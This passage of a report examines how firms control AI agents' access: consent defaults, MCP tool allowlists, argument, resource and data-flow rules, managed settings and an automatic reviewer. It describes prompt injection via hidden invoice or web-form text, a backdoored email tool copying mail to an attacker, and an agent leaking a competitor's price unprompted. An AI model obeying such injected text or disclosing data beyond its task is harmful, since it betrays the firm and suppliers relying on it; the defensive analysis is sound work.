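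But a Drift administrator could be a marketing manager who runs the chat window on the company's website. Neither Salesloft nor the investigators say whether customers' IT or security departments had assessed Drift, or whether anyone outside marketing and sales knew what it could read. So although companies had officially adopted Drift, we can't say that all of them had approved it centrally.

Central approval might not have made much difference. The attackers stole the tokens from the supplier, and a token works equally well whoever authorised it. A careful security department might have rejected Drift or limited it to fewer records. But if the department had approved the access Drift requested, the company would have been just as exposed.

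### Microsoft's new defaults for user consent

Microsoft (2025) announced in June that, by default, employees would no longer be able to give outside applications access to their organisation's files and sites on Microsoft 365, and would have to ask an administrator to consent instead. Its stated reason was that user consent "can lead to overexposure of an organization's content". Both malicious software and honest services can receive files that the organisation wouldn't want them to have.

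*Microsoft Tightens App Permissions After ChatGPT Sparks Data Security Concerns*, a consultant's blog post, links the change to AI. OpenAI had recently let ChatGPT's research tool connect to Microsoft 365 data with an ordinary user's consent, and many IT departments noticed for the first time how much the old default allowed. Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention ChatGPT, so the link is a plausible guess.

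Microsoft later extended the rule twice. The first extension, described in Microsoft's *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025), covered email, calendars, chats and meetings. It brought 20 more permissions under the rule, according to Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy now blocks 20 additional permissions*. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced another eight.

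| Planned rollout | What came to need an administrator's consent | Permissions added |
|---|---|---|
| July–August 2025 | Files and sites | 4 |
| October–November 2025 | Email, calendars, Teams chats and meetings | 20 |
| June–July 2026 | Contacts, people and tasks | 8 |

The rule applies to organisations that let Microsoft manage their consent settings, which is the default for new customers. It doesn't affect those that wrote their own consent policy. Applications that employees had already connected still work, as they did after Salesforce's change, but new users of the same applications need an administrator's approval.

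Microsoft also exempted several popular mail applications, including Apple Mail and Thunderbird, so employees could still connect them without an administrator's approval. In effect, Microsoft keeps a short central allowlist for its customers, and it updates the policy automatically. A firm that accepts the default leaves part of the decision to Microsoft, even though its own administrators handle the requests.

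The restrictions mostly concern access to information, which is consistent with Microsoft's worry about overexposure. Microsoft's published list includes permissions to read and change mail but not "Mail.Send", which lets an application send mail as the user. The eight permissions added in 2026 don't include it either. The finance employee would need an administrator's consent before an agent could read her invoices, but she could apparently still let it email suppliers in her name unless her firm had set a stricter policy.

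Organisations that restrict consent have to set up a way for employees to request approval, because Microsoft warned that blocked employees otherwise can't send a request to an administrator. Microsoft's *Manage consent to applications and evaluate consent requests* advises these organisations to limit the burden on support staff and to prevent employees from using unmanaged accounts with outside applications. An employee could also get around the restriction by connecting an agent to a personal account, and the firm couldn't see or revoke that connection.

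### No figures on whether the tighter defaults worked

Microsoft and Salesforce both justified these changes by citing security principles, and neither appears to have published before-and-after data. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft to Block Users Granting Third-Party App Access to User Sites* (2025) took Microsoft's mention of a "minimum security benchmark" to mean the company's own cloud security benchmark, which sets out good practice but doesn't measure the effect of changing defaults.

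We can be confident that the new rules block some dangerous connections, because an employee can't connect the callers' fake application if Salesforce refuses it. We don't know how many such connections the old defaults allowed, or how many malicious applications administrators now approve by mistake. We also don't know how long employees wait for a decision, or how often they give up and use a personal account.

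Microsoft is well placed to find out by comparing organisations that follow its managed policy with those that use their own, before and after each stage of the rollout. Organisations that write their own policies probably have more security staff, so comparing the two groups only after the change would mislead. Comparing how much each group changed would partly correct for this. Any benefit might take time to appear, because connections made before the change still work.

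### Scattered and correlated failures

The callers had to deceive somebody at each company, whereas the attackers who broke into Drift got tokens for hundreds of companies at once. User consent creates many separate opportunities for error. Administrator approval of a widely used supplier avoids many of those errors, but the remaining failures can affect all the supplier's customers on the same day.

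Suppose 700 firms let their employees choose applications, and each firm has an independent 5% chance per year of connecting one that steals its data. In a typical year about 35 firms would have data stolen, and rarely fewer than 20 or more than 50. Now suppose all 700 firms approve the same supplier instead, and it has a 5% chance per year of a breach that exposes all of them. The average is still 35 firms a year, but no firms would be affected in 19 years out of 20, and all 700 would be affected in the other.

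Each firm's own risk is 5% in both cases, so correlation alone gives it no reason to avoid a popular supplier. Correlation matters more to insurers, to investigators who have to help all the affected firms at once, and to customers whose details several of the firms hold. A supplier's popularity may also raise the 5%, since a supplier that many companies trust is a valuable target, as Bit9 was.

Correlation matters much more to a firm when it is among the firm's own accounts. Suppose each of the finance employee's 2,000 colleagues connects a different agent to their mailbox, and each agent's vendor has a 1% chance per year of a breach. On average, the firm loses 20 mailboxes a year. If its administrators choose one vendor with a 0.1% chance of a breach, the average falls to two, but the firm now has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of losing all 2,000 mailboxes at once. Most firms would probably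 still prefer the safer vendor, though they should plan for the worst case.

User consent can put more than one person's data at risk. A Salesforce database is shared, so a single deceived employee may expose the records of every customer she can look up. A caller also needs to deceive only one employee. If each employee has a 5% chance of believing him, he has a 64% chance of fooling at least one of the 20 he phones. If only two administrators can approve applications and they are just as gullible, his chance falls to about 10%.

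Employees' choices aren't really independent either. People tend to pick well-known products, so if a firm lets everyone choose, half its staff may connect the same agent. The firm then has the correlated risk, but nobody has assessed the vendor.

We can't tell which arrangement is safer from the counts of about 20 and more than 700 organisations. The first is an early count of companies that callers had targeted, and the second is a count of companies that a theft might have affected. Nobody has published how many companies allowed employee consent or had connected Drift to Salesforce, so we can't calculate a rate for either incident. The first incident also involved a malicious application, while the second involved theft from a legitimate one. Administrator approval can help to keep out malicious applications but does little to prevent that kind of theft.

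Limiting what each connection can reach reduces the damage it can do, whether an employee or an administrator approved it. The finance employee's firm could ask suppliers to send invoices to a separate mailbox, and let its administrators connect an approved agent only to that mailbox. If someone then stole the agent vendor's tokens, as happened with Drift Email, the thief could read the invoices but not the firm's other mail.

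## What a central list can control for an agent

Giving an agent access to only one mailbox limits what a thief could steal, but the firm still has to decide which tools the agent may use there. The obvious way is to extend the application allowlist to cover agents' tools. An allowlist depends on three assumptions. The first is that each item has a stable identity, so the program that runs tomorrow is the one somebody approved. The second is that an item's identity predicts its behaviour, so somebody who approves an accounting program knows roughly what it will do. The third is that administrators can judge items one at a time, because approving the accounting program doesn't make the calculator dangerous.

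These three premises were never wholly true of applications, as attackers showed by misusing approved programs, and they are even less true of agents' tools. A firm can do a lot to restore stable identity for tools that run on its own computers. The other two premises are harder to restore, because the risk depends on what the agent does with a tool and what else the agent can reach.

### How the Model Context Protocol works

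Current allowlists for agents' tools mostly govern connections made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In its documentation (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the host is the application the employee uses, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or the code editor VS Code. The host connects to one or more *MCP servers*, which are programs that offer tools. An MCP server can run on the employee's own computer or remotely, on the machines of the company that provides it.

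The host requests a list of tools from each server. Each entry has the tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a specification of its arguments, which are the details a call has to supply. An email tool's arguments might be a recipient, a subject and a body. The host combines the lists into one for the model and sends each tool call to the server that offers the tool.

The list of tools can change while the agent is working. A server can notify the host that its tools have changed, and the host typically fetches the new list and updates what the model can use. This process doesn't require an administrator to look at the new list first.

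The Model Context Protocol leaves most decisions about permission to the host. Its November 2025 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) required hosts to get the user's consent before using any tool, but stated that the protocol couldn't enforce this. The July 2026 version makes central control somewhat easier. According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each request to a remote server now carries the tool's name in a header, a label outside the main message. A firm can route these requests through a gateway that allows a search tool but blocks a delete tool. However, the arguments remain in the message itself, so a gateway that reads only the headers can't check whether an email is going to a legitimate recipient.

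### Registries and allowlists in current products

Microsoft's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, registries, and allow lists* distinguishes a registry, which is a catalogue of MCP servers, from an allowlist, which is a policy about which of them may run. The distinction matters because being in a registry may mean very little. When the Model Context Protocol (2025) project launched its official public registry, it described the entries as information self-reported by the servers' maintainers. The registry's maintainers can remove malicious entries after someone reports them. A company can build a private registry from the public one and include only the servers it has approved.

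GitHub offers companies two ways to restrict the servers that its coding assistant, Copilot, may use. A company can host a private registry and choose the "Registry only" setting, but GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* warns that this setting checks only a server's name or ID, and that users can get around it by editing a configuration file. GitHub recommends the second method, a settings file that administrators control and users can't override, which became generally available in August 2026.

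GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) explains that administrators can identify a remote server by its web address and a local one by the exact command that starts it. They can also use a server's name, but only for convenience, because users choose the names and could call any server "invoices". Copilot blocks any configuration that is malformed or that it can't verify.

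Anthropic offers similar controls for Claude Code, but they are off by default, so anyone using it can connect any server. Anthropic checks servers against listing criteria before adding them to its own directory, but doesn't audit their security. Administrators can deploy a fixed set of servers and block the rest, or write an allowlist that filters the servers employees add. Unless administrators also turn on a setting that makes their allowlist the only one, Claude Code merges it with each user's own list, so users can still allow any server.

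A blocked server can also disappear from Claude Code without a message explaining that policy is the reason. Anthropic advises administrators to tell the affected users. Otherwise, an employee may think the tool is broken and spend an hour trying to fix it, or find another way to do the job.

Approving an address or a command is more like identifying an application by its file location than by its hash. One of Anthropic's examples is a command beginning with "npx", which can download and run a package. An exact match confirms that the employee's computer will run the approved command, but if the command doesn't specify a version, the code it downloads may be different next month.

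### Tools that change after approval

A *rug pull* is an attack in which a tool becomes malicious after people have come to trust it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes servers that pass a security review and then replace their tools' descriptions, redirect requests to another address, or add a hidden function to their code. It noted in March 2026 that hosts did not alert users when a tool's definition changed.

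Tools also change often for ordinary reasons, so a change is a poor sign of an attack. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) followed MCP servers over successive versions and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. A firm that required a new review after every change would have to review many harmless ones, but without those reviews a malicious change could go unnoticed.

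The public registry is little help in spotting important changes to a server's tools. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared successive entries for 8,900 servers and notes that the registry keeps versions of a server's description, package and address, but not of its tools' definitions. A developer could turn a tool that reads invoices into one that also deletes them without any change in the registry.

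Even an exact version number may not be enough, because a remote service can change while still reporting the same version. For *ProbeID* (2026), researchers repeatedly sent identical requests to tools on 16 MCP servers over 11 weeks. From day 22 onwards, the same seven tools behaved differently from before, although no server's reported version number had changed. The researchers treat such a change as a reason to check the tool again, since it may have an innocent cause. In a simulated rug pull, their checks reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%.

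A firm has much more control over a tool that runs on its own computers than over a remote one. It can keep a copy of the version it reviewed and refuse updates until somebody has looked at them. For a remote tool, it can record a hash of the name, description and arguments and block the tool if any of these change, but this would not detect a change to the code alone.

### The email tool that copied everything

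Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. In 2025, someone unconnected with the company published a package called "postmark-mcp" on npm, a public library of code. It let an agent send email through Postmark. Postmark says the impostor "built trust over 15 versions" and then added a backdoor in version 1.0.16. From then on, the package sent a blind copy of every email to a server outside the user's organisation.

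The malicious change to the postmark-mcp package took one line of code, according to *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* by ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team. The package copied emails, which could include invoices, password reset links and internal messages. The malicious version came out on September 17, and OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, listed it nine days later in *Malicious code in postmark-mcp (npm)* (2025).

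An agent using the package did what its user asked, with email access she had validly given it. The harm came from the tool, not from the agent misjudging its task. The user's consent screen, the agent's credential and the visible tool call would all have looked the same before and after the update.

The amount of mail the attacker obtained is uncertain. ThaiCERT reports more than 1,643 downloads, but one person can download a package several times and never use it. Koi Security, the security vendor that discovered the backdoor, wrote of "thousands upon thousands of stolen emails". That is plausible for a tool that sends email automatically, but a security vendor has a reason to emphasise the danger.

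The effect of a central allowlist would have depended on its entries. A firm that hadn't approved postmark-mcp would have blocked it from the start. A firm that had approved only version 1.0.15 would have kept running the harmless version, and a reviewer comparing it with 1.0.16 would have had one new line to notice. A firm that had approved the package by name, or by a command without a version number, would have received the backdoor automatically. A check on the publisher might have kept the package out, since Postmark had never published its MCP server on npm. Testing the first 15 versions would have revealed nothing wrong, because the impostor had copied the code of Postmark's genuine server, as ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* reports.

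An approved address can also change owners while its entry on the list stays the same. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) describes a flaw that Noma Security found in Salesforce's agents in 2025. Hidden instructions in a web form could make an agent send customer data to a domain on a trusted list. The domain's registration had expired, so someone else could buy it for $5 while it was still on the list.

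Dead entries like this may be common. MCPEvol-Bench found that the share of working remote MCP servers fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in three months. Most of the failed servers probably had technical faults rather than expired domains, but administrators have good reason to remove any server that has stopped responding.

### One tool with many uses

Suppose the finance employee's firm finds a trustworthy email tool and locks it to one version. The agent can use it to ask a supplier about an invoice or to send the supplier's bank details to a fraudster. Both actions call the same approved tool with the same valid credential, and only the arguments differ.

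Office programs have always had harmful uses, but an employee normally decides what to do with them. An organisation that approved an email program was therefore relying partly on the judgement of the person using it. That judgement may be missing when an agent uses the program, because the agent's decisions can depend on text that a stranger wrote.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets servers label how risky their tools are. Four labels indicate whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy anything, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An unlabelled tool counts as risky on every point. The labels are only hints, because a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files.

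Even an accurate label doesn't show whether a particular call is safe. An email tool deals with the outside world whether it sends a query or the whole payroll, so both calls have the same label. Labels are more useful when an organisation wants to rule out a whole category of action. For example, GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode, which about 17% of its users turn on. This mode prevents the agent from changing code but not from reading something confidential.

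Whether a call is harmless can also depend on who will see the result. Kolhe, who works for Okta, which sells access controls, repeats a scenario from the OpenID Foundation. A finance chief connects an agent to a shared chat channel using her own credentials. A junior analyst asks about the quarter's pay budget, and the agent replies with documents that include the chief executive's salary. Every access check passed because the finance chief was entitled to read them. The same tool would have done no harm if the finance chief had asked the question in a private conversation.

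### Safe tools that leak data together

An administrator can approve tools months apart that together give an agent the lethal trifecta of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The Model Context Protocol project's post describes a demonstration by researchers that combined a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool for running code. The post concludes that the risk depends on the whole session, because users routinely combine tools from several servers.

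In the finance case, suppose Northgate Paper sends an invoice for 100 boxes at $42 each. The ledger shows an agreed price of $39, so the agent should email Northgate to query the extra $300. It has to read the ledger and email the supplier, and the firm has approved both.

The ledger also shows that Hale Paper, a competitor, charges $36. The agent could include this price in its email because hidden text in the invoice asked for "comparable rates", or it might do so without any attack, to help argue that $42 is too much. Northgate would then learn Hale's confidential price. The tools and the recipient are the same as in the proper email, so an administrator who had approved each tool and recipient separately would have no entry on the list to correct.

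Approving combinations instead of single tools quickly becomes impractical, because 40 tools form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. It is easier to label each tool by whether it reads private data, takes in untrusted content or communicates outside, and then restrict sessions whose tools together do all three. For 40 tools, that takes 120 judgements.

Willison (2025) describes an even simpler scheme from Tim Kellogg. A tool is red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions, and blue if it does something an attacker mustn't be able to trigger. The agent should avoid mixing the two. Somebody still has to label every tool, and a wrong label could allow a dangerous combination.

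Such rules are safe, but they also block legitimate work. Reading an invoice is red and emailing on the firm's behalf is blue, so Kellogg's rule would stop the finance agent from doing its job in one session. The firm could split the work between two agents. The first would read each invoice and output only a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount. Ordinary software would check the format, and the second agent would consult the ledger and write the email without seeing the invoice. Hidden text in the invoice could not reach the second agent. But that agent could still mention Hale's price on its own initiative, because it would have the whole ledger and an email tool.

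### Rules about arguments

Checking the arguments of each call is one way to distinguish a proper email from a harmful one. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this. A policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool under certain conditions. For example, a rule could allow the email tool only when the recipient is Northgate's address in the supplier record. Progent applies the rules that forbid calls before those that allow them, and blocks any call that no rule covers. Ordinary software performs the check, so a persuasive instruction in an invoice can't change how the rules are applied.

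Writing rules for every task would be tedious, so a language model drafts them from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. This is risky because text the agent has read could influence the revisions, so Progent applies a new policy automatically only if it allows no calls that the current policy forbids. For example, a revision that narrowed the allowed email recipients from all suppliers to Northgate alone would take effect automatically. A revision that added an address from an invoice would need a person's approval, or the system could refuse it automatically.

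Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the data. The attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it, and the agent remained about as good at its tasks. On another benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These results are impressive because the system accepted every proposed expansion, to simulate a careless user. The first draft of the rules alone cut the AgentDojo figure to 2.5%, so most of the benefit apparently came from starting each task with a short list of permitted calls.

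The tests don't show whether Progent would stop the Hale leak, because Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the privileges a task needs, and this task requires emailing Northgate. A rule could check the body of the email, but trying to list every way to reveal a price would be hopeless. It would be more practical to allow only a fixed template with spaces for the invoice number and the two amounts.

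An organisation can also write general rules that apply to every task. The task's own rules decide any call that the general rules neither allow nor forbid. A firm that wanted its agents never to change bank details would therefore have to forbid this explicitly in the general rules. Otherwise, the model that drafts the task's rules could permit it.

### Rules about resources

Another approach is to control which records the agent can reach. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) organises an application's data as a tree. A calendar, for example, divides into years, months and days. A permission combines a part of the tree with an action, such as reading July 2026. An agent with only that permission can't read August or delete anything in July.

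The application's developer has to supply a function that translates each call into the permissions it needs. AC4A allows the call only if the user's grants cover all of those permissions. If the ledger's tree were divided by supplier, a request to read the accounts of Northgate and Hale would need permission for both, so AC4A would block it if the agent had permission for Northgate alone. This would prevent the Hale leak, provided the agent handled one supplier at a time. An agent with permission to read both accounts for a batch of invoices could still mix them up.

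AC4A relies on the developer's function being correct. If the function reports that a request needs only January's records when the request also returns half of February's, AC4A will let the February records through. An accounting software vendor would have to write this function and update it whenever the software changed, and a firm using an old ledger might have nobody to do it. Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A on a simple game and a flight-booking task. These demonstrations show that the system can work with real applications, but not how often it would stop an attack.

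AC4A assumes that users grant an agent's permissions, but says a supervisor or legal department could do so instead. It can also have a language model grant whatever permissions the agent seems to need, a setting the paper describes as not secure at all. An agent that could get any permission by trying to use it would have no effective limit.

### Rules about where data may go

Information-flow control addresses the Hale leak most directly, because it tracks data after the agent has read it. Each piece of data has a label, and anything computed from it inherits the label. The $39 price would be labelled "Northgate" and the $36 price "Hale". The statement "you are $3 above your competitor" depends on both prices, so it would inherit both labels, even though it mentions neither Hale nor its price. A rule that Northgate may receive only data whose only label is "Northgate" would block it.

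Zhou and Zhang describe two systems of this kind. CaMeL separates planning a task from processing data, and tracks which values depend on which others. Fides tracks labels for both secrecy and trustworthiness, so it can also stop untrusted text from influencing an important action. Both need somebody to decide when data may leave despite its label. For example, the head of finance might allow a supplier to learn what the firm has recorded about that supplier's invoices.

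Kolhe proposes a simpler test, under which an agent may use only data that everyone who will see its answer is already entitled to see. That would work well in the chat channel but not for suppliers, who have no right to open the ledger, so the agent could never tell them anything in it. The firm would still need a separate rule about what each supplier may be told.

Tracking data is harder when a language model does the writing. If the agent reads the whole ledger and then writes an email, it may be impossible to tell which entries influenced the wording. A cautious system would give the email every supplier's label and block it, even if the email was proper. To avoid this, the agent would have to handle each supplier separately or use a system like CaMeL that keeps values apart. Labels can also be wrong. If somebody stored Hale's price in a note on Northgate's account, the rule would let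 the agent send it to Northgate.

| Rule | Example in the finance task | Who has to write it | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arguments | Email only Northgate's recorded address | Administrators write general rules; a model or the employee drafts those for each task | Hale's prices in an email to Northgate |
| On resources | Read only Northgate's account | The accounting software's developer maps calls to accounts; the head of finance or the employee grants access | Northgate's account details in an email to someone else |
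| On data flow | Send Northgate only data labelled "Northgate" | The head of finance decides who may receive what; developers attach the labels | Data with the wrong label |

None of these rules would reliably have caught the postmark-mcp backdoor. The agent's call contained only the intended recipient, and the package added the blind copy after Progent would have checked the call. Zhou and Zhang note more generally that a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service creates a new disclosure, even if its name and arguments stay the same. The firm's mail service could have refused the extra recipient if it checked addresses itself. Otherwise the firm depended on having approved the right version of the tool, so an organisation with finer rules still needs the list of tools.

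### What carries over from application allowlisting

Blocking unknown tools by default carries over to agents best. A list of prohibited tools would probably not have included postmark-mcp until late September 2025, after the package had been copying emails for more than a week. A firm that allowed only approved tools, and had never approved postmark-mcp, would have blocked it without knowing it was malicious.

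An inventory is also at least as valuable for agents as for applications. Koi Security's co-founder told ITPro that MCP servers "don't appear in any asset inventory". When a firm learns that a tool has a backdoor, it needs to find out quickly which employees have the tool, which version they run and which credentials the tool could use. It then has to revoke those credentials and work out whose mail the tool has exposed. Administrators can set Claude Code to record which servers and tools people use. They could start by recording use without blocking anything, as with an application allowlist in audit mode, to learn which tools people depend on.

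Regular review carries over too, but it has to be more frequent and cover more than version numbers. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) measured changes in the descriptions of MCP servers over 89 days and found that rechecking mainly the servers with a history of changes would miss too many others. It recommends tying each approval to the exact content reviewed and rechecking everything at intervals. The study covered the registry's descriptions rather than the working tools, so it doesn't show how often a firm should test the tools.

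A firm can make its list more informative by approving narrower tools. Instead of giving the agent a general email tool and access to the whole ledger, the firm's developers could build a "query invoice" tool that accepts only an invoice number. The tool would look up the invoice, take the supplier's address from the firm's records, and fill in a template with the two amounts. The agent could query the wrong invoice, but it couldn't choose the recipient or mention Hale. The firm could predict the tool's behaviour from its list entry about as well as it can for a single-purpose program, but it would need people to build and maintain a separate tool for each kind of task.

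## Dividing the decision among administrators, users and automatic reviewers

A firm can't build a separate narrow tool for every task, so employees will keep needing access that nobody anticipated. If administrators handle every request, employees wait and work around the rules, but if employees decide alone, they approve too much. A firm can instead have administrators set limits and let employees choose within them, let colleagues vote on what to allow, let employees make temporary exceptions that somebody reviews afterwards, or have a separate model review the agent's actions. It can also combine these methods, as the makers of coding agents already do with central limits and automatic review.

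### Central limits with user choice inside them

The developers who maintain our finance department's invoice tool might use Claude Code, which takes its settings from several places. Each developer has a settings file, a project can have one that everybody working on it shares, and administrators can deploy managed settings to every machine. Anthropic ranks managed settings above the others, so if an administrator turns something off, a developer can't turn it back on in her own file. In a few cases her setting still applies, but only if it is stricter than the administrator's.

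In Claude Code, a deny rule blocks an action, an ask rule requires approval for it, and an allow rule lets it run without approval. Anthropic explains that Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match even if a later rule is more specific. So if an administrator denies access to a folder and a developer allows access to one file in it, the agent still can't read the file.

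Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* gives a short example of a central policy. The policy stops the agent from reading a project's "secrets" folder and a file called ".env", where programmers often keep passwords and keys. It also turns off the mode that skips permission requests and makes Claude Code ignore all permission rules except the administrators' own.

This last setting determines how much choice developers have. Without it, a developer tired of approving the same test command can write a rule that allows it, though a rule allowing the secrets folder would have no effect. With it, Claude Code ignores all her permission rules, so she has to keep approving the test command or persuade an administrator to allow it. She also loses the protection of her own deny and ask rules, such as one forbidding the agent to touch a folder of her notes. A firm that wants developers to choose within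 limits should therefore leave this setting out and put those limits in deny rules.

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes a similar distinction in Codex between requirements, which users can't override, and managed defaults, which users can change during a session but which return when Codex next starts. If a user's setting conflicts with a requirement, Codex switches to a compatible one and tells the user. The command rules in administrators' requirements can forbid a command or make Codex ask before running it, but can't allow it, and the strictest matching rule applies. Administrators can also set different requirements for different groups. For example, the finance department's agents might be allowed only to read files, while the developers' agents can also change them.

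OpenAI (2026) describes how it configures Codex for its own staff. Codex has to run in a sandbox, a restricted environment that controls which files it can change and whether it can reach the network. OpenAI allows connections to expected sites, blocks some others, such as a public site for sharing text, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. This is a sensible use of people's attention because they don't have to repeatedly approve connections to the company's own website and can't approve a blocked site by mistake.

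Managed settings for Claude Code don't restrict other companies' agents, and they don't cover all of Anthropic's products in the same way. The finance employee would be more likely to use Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work. According to Anthropic, Cowork sessions on her computer normally follow a policy stored there, but they don't fetch the managed settings that administrators enter in Anthropic's online console. Sessions on Anthropic's remote machines have no device policy to read. A firm that wrote its whole policy in the console might wrongly assume that it covered her use of Cowork.

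A developer with administrative rights on her machine can also edit the managed file, which is another reason to restrict those rights. Anthropic warns that a deny rule for a shell command matches the command's text and isn't a security boundary around the program, so it recommends a sandbox when the limit must be enforced.

Vendors also have to decide what happens when a policy is missing or broken. Claude Code won't start if a managed settings file isn't valid. Codex starts without its online requirements if it can't fetch them and has no valid saved copy, so people can still work during a network fault, but without those limits. A firm that can't accept this can also install a requirements file on each machine.

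### Approval by colleagues

Allowlisting was harder for Google than for most companies because it wanted its staff to be free to install software that nobody had vetted. It blocked unknown programs on Macs with a tool called Santa and built a voting system, Upvote, to decide which to allow. *Peer reviewed 'allow' and 'deny' software installation decisions to enable scalable protection* (Suh and Saltonstall, 2021) describes the procedure.

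When an employee tries to run an unknown program, Santa blocks it and Upvote lets her vote to allow it. She sees an analysis from VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. Once the votes reach a local threshold, the people who voted for the program can run it, and anyone who wants it later has to vote too. If the votes reach a much higher global threshold, everybody can run it. If any voter flags the program as malware, voting stops until an administrator has reviewed it.

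*Social Voting for Santa*, Stamerjohann's presentation of a similar system from the software company Zentral, shows a program being allowed for its voters at five votes, allowed for everybody at 50, and banned at minus 26. It suggests that administrators first approve the most important programs, about 80% of the list, and leave the other 20% to voting.

The malware flag matters more than the votes in favour. Suppose each person who considers a malicious program has an independent 5% chance of recognising and flagging it. There is a 77% chance that none of the first five people will flag it, so the local threshold offers those voters little protection, but only an 8% chance that none of the first 50 will. A few careful people can therefore protect the rest of the company, as Felt and colleagues had hoped phone users would do through reviews. The calculation is optimistic because people who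 see 30 votes in favour may assume that somebody else has checked.

Google's voters could in principle approve malware if nobody flagged it. According to North Pole Security's *Peer consensus, not a ticket queue*, a commercial system built on Santa reduces that risk by screening each program before counting any votes, and no number of votes can approve known malware. Administrators can set different thresholds for different groups, reverse any decision, and see who voted for what. However, the screening catches only malware that a scanner recognises, so stopping a newly written malicious program would still depend on the voters.

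There is little evidence on how well voting works. North Pole Security says Google used voting for over a decade on more than 100,000 Macs, which suggests it was practical. But neither the vendor nor Suh and Saltonstall report how many malicious programs employees approved, or how long people waited for votes. Google also let some employees who build new programs opt out of the default block, so voting evidently didn't suit everyone.

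Colleagues could vote on agents' tools in the same way, perhaps to decide what enters a firm's registry of approved tools. The "postmark-mcp" package shows the danger of relying on their experience. People could have used its first 15 versions without trouble and sincerely voted for it. If those votes covered the whole package, the firm would also have approved the version with the backdoor. Even if the firm had required a new vote for each version, voters would have seen an email tool that appeared to work.

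Voting is also unsuitable for most individual tool calls. Fifty people can judge the same spreadsheet program, but only two or three may know whether Northgate Paper should receive a particular email, and the agent can't wait for a vote. The finance employee's colleagues also can't consent on behalf of the suppliers whose prices are in the ledger. They can judge whether a tool is useful and looks trustworthy, while the head of finance decides what data it may reach.

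### Exceptions that somebody reviews afterwards

Sometimes an employee needs access before anyone can approve it. Suppose a colleague falls ill on the last day of the month, and the finance employee has to check the invoices of a supplier whose account she can't normally open. A firm could let her open it for two hours without prior approval, provided she gives a reason and the head of finance checks the next morning what she did.

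In 1999, Dean Povey proposed an approach of this kind called "optimistic security", which let people exceed their normal privileges when they judged it necessary, but only if the system recorded their actions and could reverse them. Xia Zhao and Eric Johnson later used game theory to study "escalation", in which employees extend their own access and the firm uses audits, rewards and penalties to discourage misuse.

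How often a firm checks exceptions can affect whether employees misuse them. Suppose an unjustified exception saves an employee an hour, which is worth $40 to her, and being caught would cost her the equivalent of $300. If the firm checks one exception in ten, her expected cost is $30, so she gains by misusing them. If it checks one in five, her expected cost rises to $60 and she loses by doing so. But if reviewers are harsh or make mistakes, people may avoid exceptions even when they need them and go back to sharing passwords.

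OpenAI's internal use of Codex has some of these features. Employees can approve an action once, or approve that type of action for the rest of the session, so the permission expires automatically. Codex can log the user's request, the approval decisions and the results of tool calls. When security software reports unusual behaviour, an AI agent examines these logs and passes its analysis to the security team. OpenAI doesn't describe a review of every exception, but its arrangement is more cautious than Povey's because employees' approvals can't override its central requirements.

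Exceptions to an approval requirement weaken it more if they don't expire. According to Anthropic, when a Claude Code user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, the permission applies to all later sessions in the same project. An approval to change files usually lasts only until the session ends. Someone who permanently approves a command to get through a busy afternoon may never review that permission.

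Agents make this approach riskier in two ways. Penalties can deter an employee but not an agent, and text in an invoice could persuade the agent that its task is urgent, so the employee should have to request the exception herself. An agent can also do a lot in two hours. If it makes 400 tool calls, the head of finance won't read them all the next morning, so the log should highlight the few that changed something or sent data out.

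Reviewing an action afterwards works best when somebody can undo it. The head of finance can correct a ledger entry but can't take back a competitor's price once Northgate has seen it. The firm could let the employee's agent read the additional account during the exception but block it from emailing anyone outside the firm until the exception ended. It would also need to start a new agent session before email resumed, because the old session would still have the supplier's prices in its input.

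### How Claude Code's automatic reviewer works

Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic reviewer, stopped far more dangerous commands than its paid testers did. Administrators can turn it off, but most interactive sessions now start with it on.

Claude Code sends only some tool calls to the reviewer. It first applies the deny, ask and allow rules, but suspends any allow rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. It then allows most read-only actions and most edits to project files, because a programmer can usually inspect and reverse those edits. The reviewer judges most of what remains, including shell commands that could change something, web requests and calls to outside tools.

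The reviewer is a language model, and its designers restricted what it can read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that it sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to talk it into approving something. It also doesn't see the results of the calls, so hostile text in a web page or file doesn't reach it directly. The reviewer now also reads the project's file of standing instructions. A separate check scans the tool results for prompt injection before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if it finds any.

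Hiding the results also keeps the reviewer from seeing where the agent got its information. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it. In the finance employee's case, the reviewer could see that the agent wanted to email a certain address, but not whether the address came from the firm's supplier record or from the invoice, which is the most important thing to know about the address.

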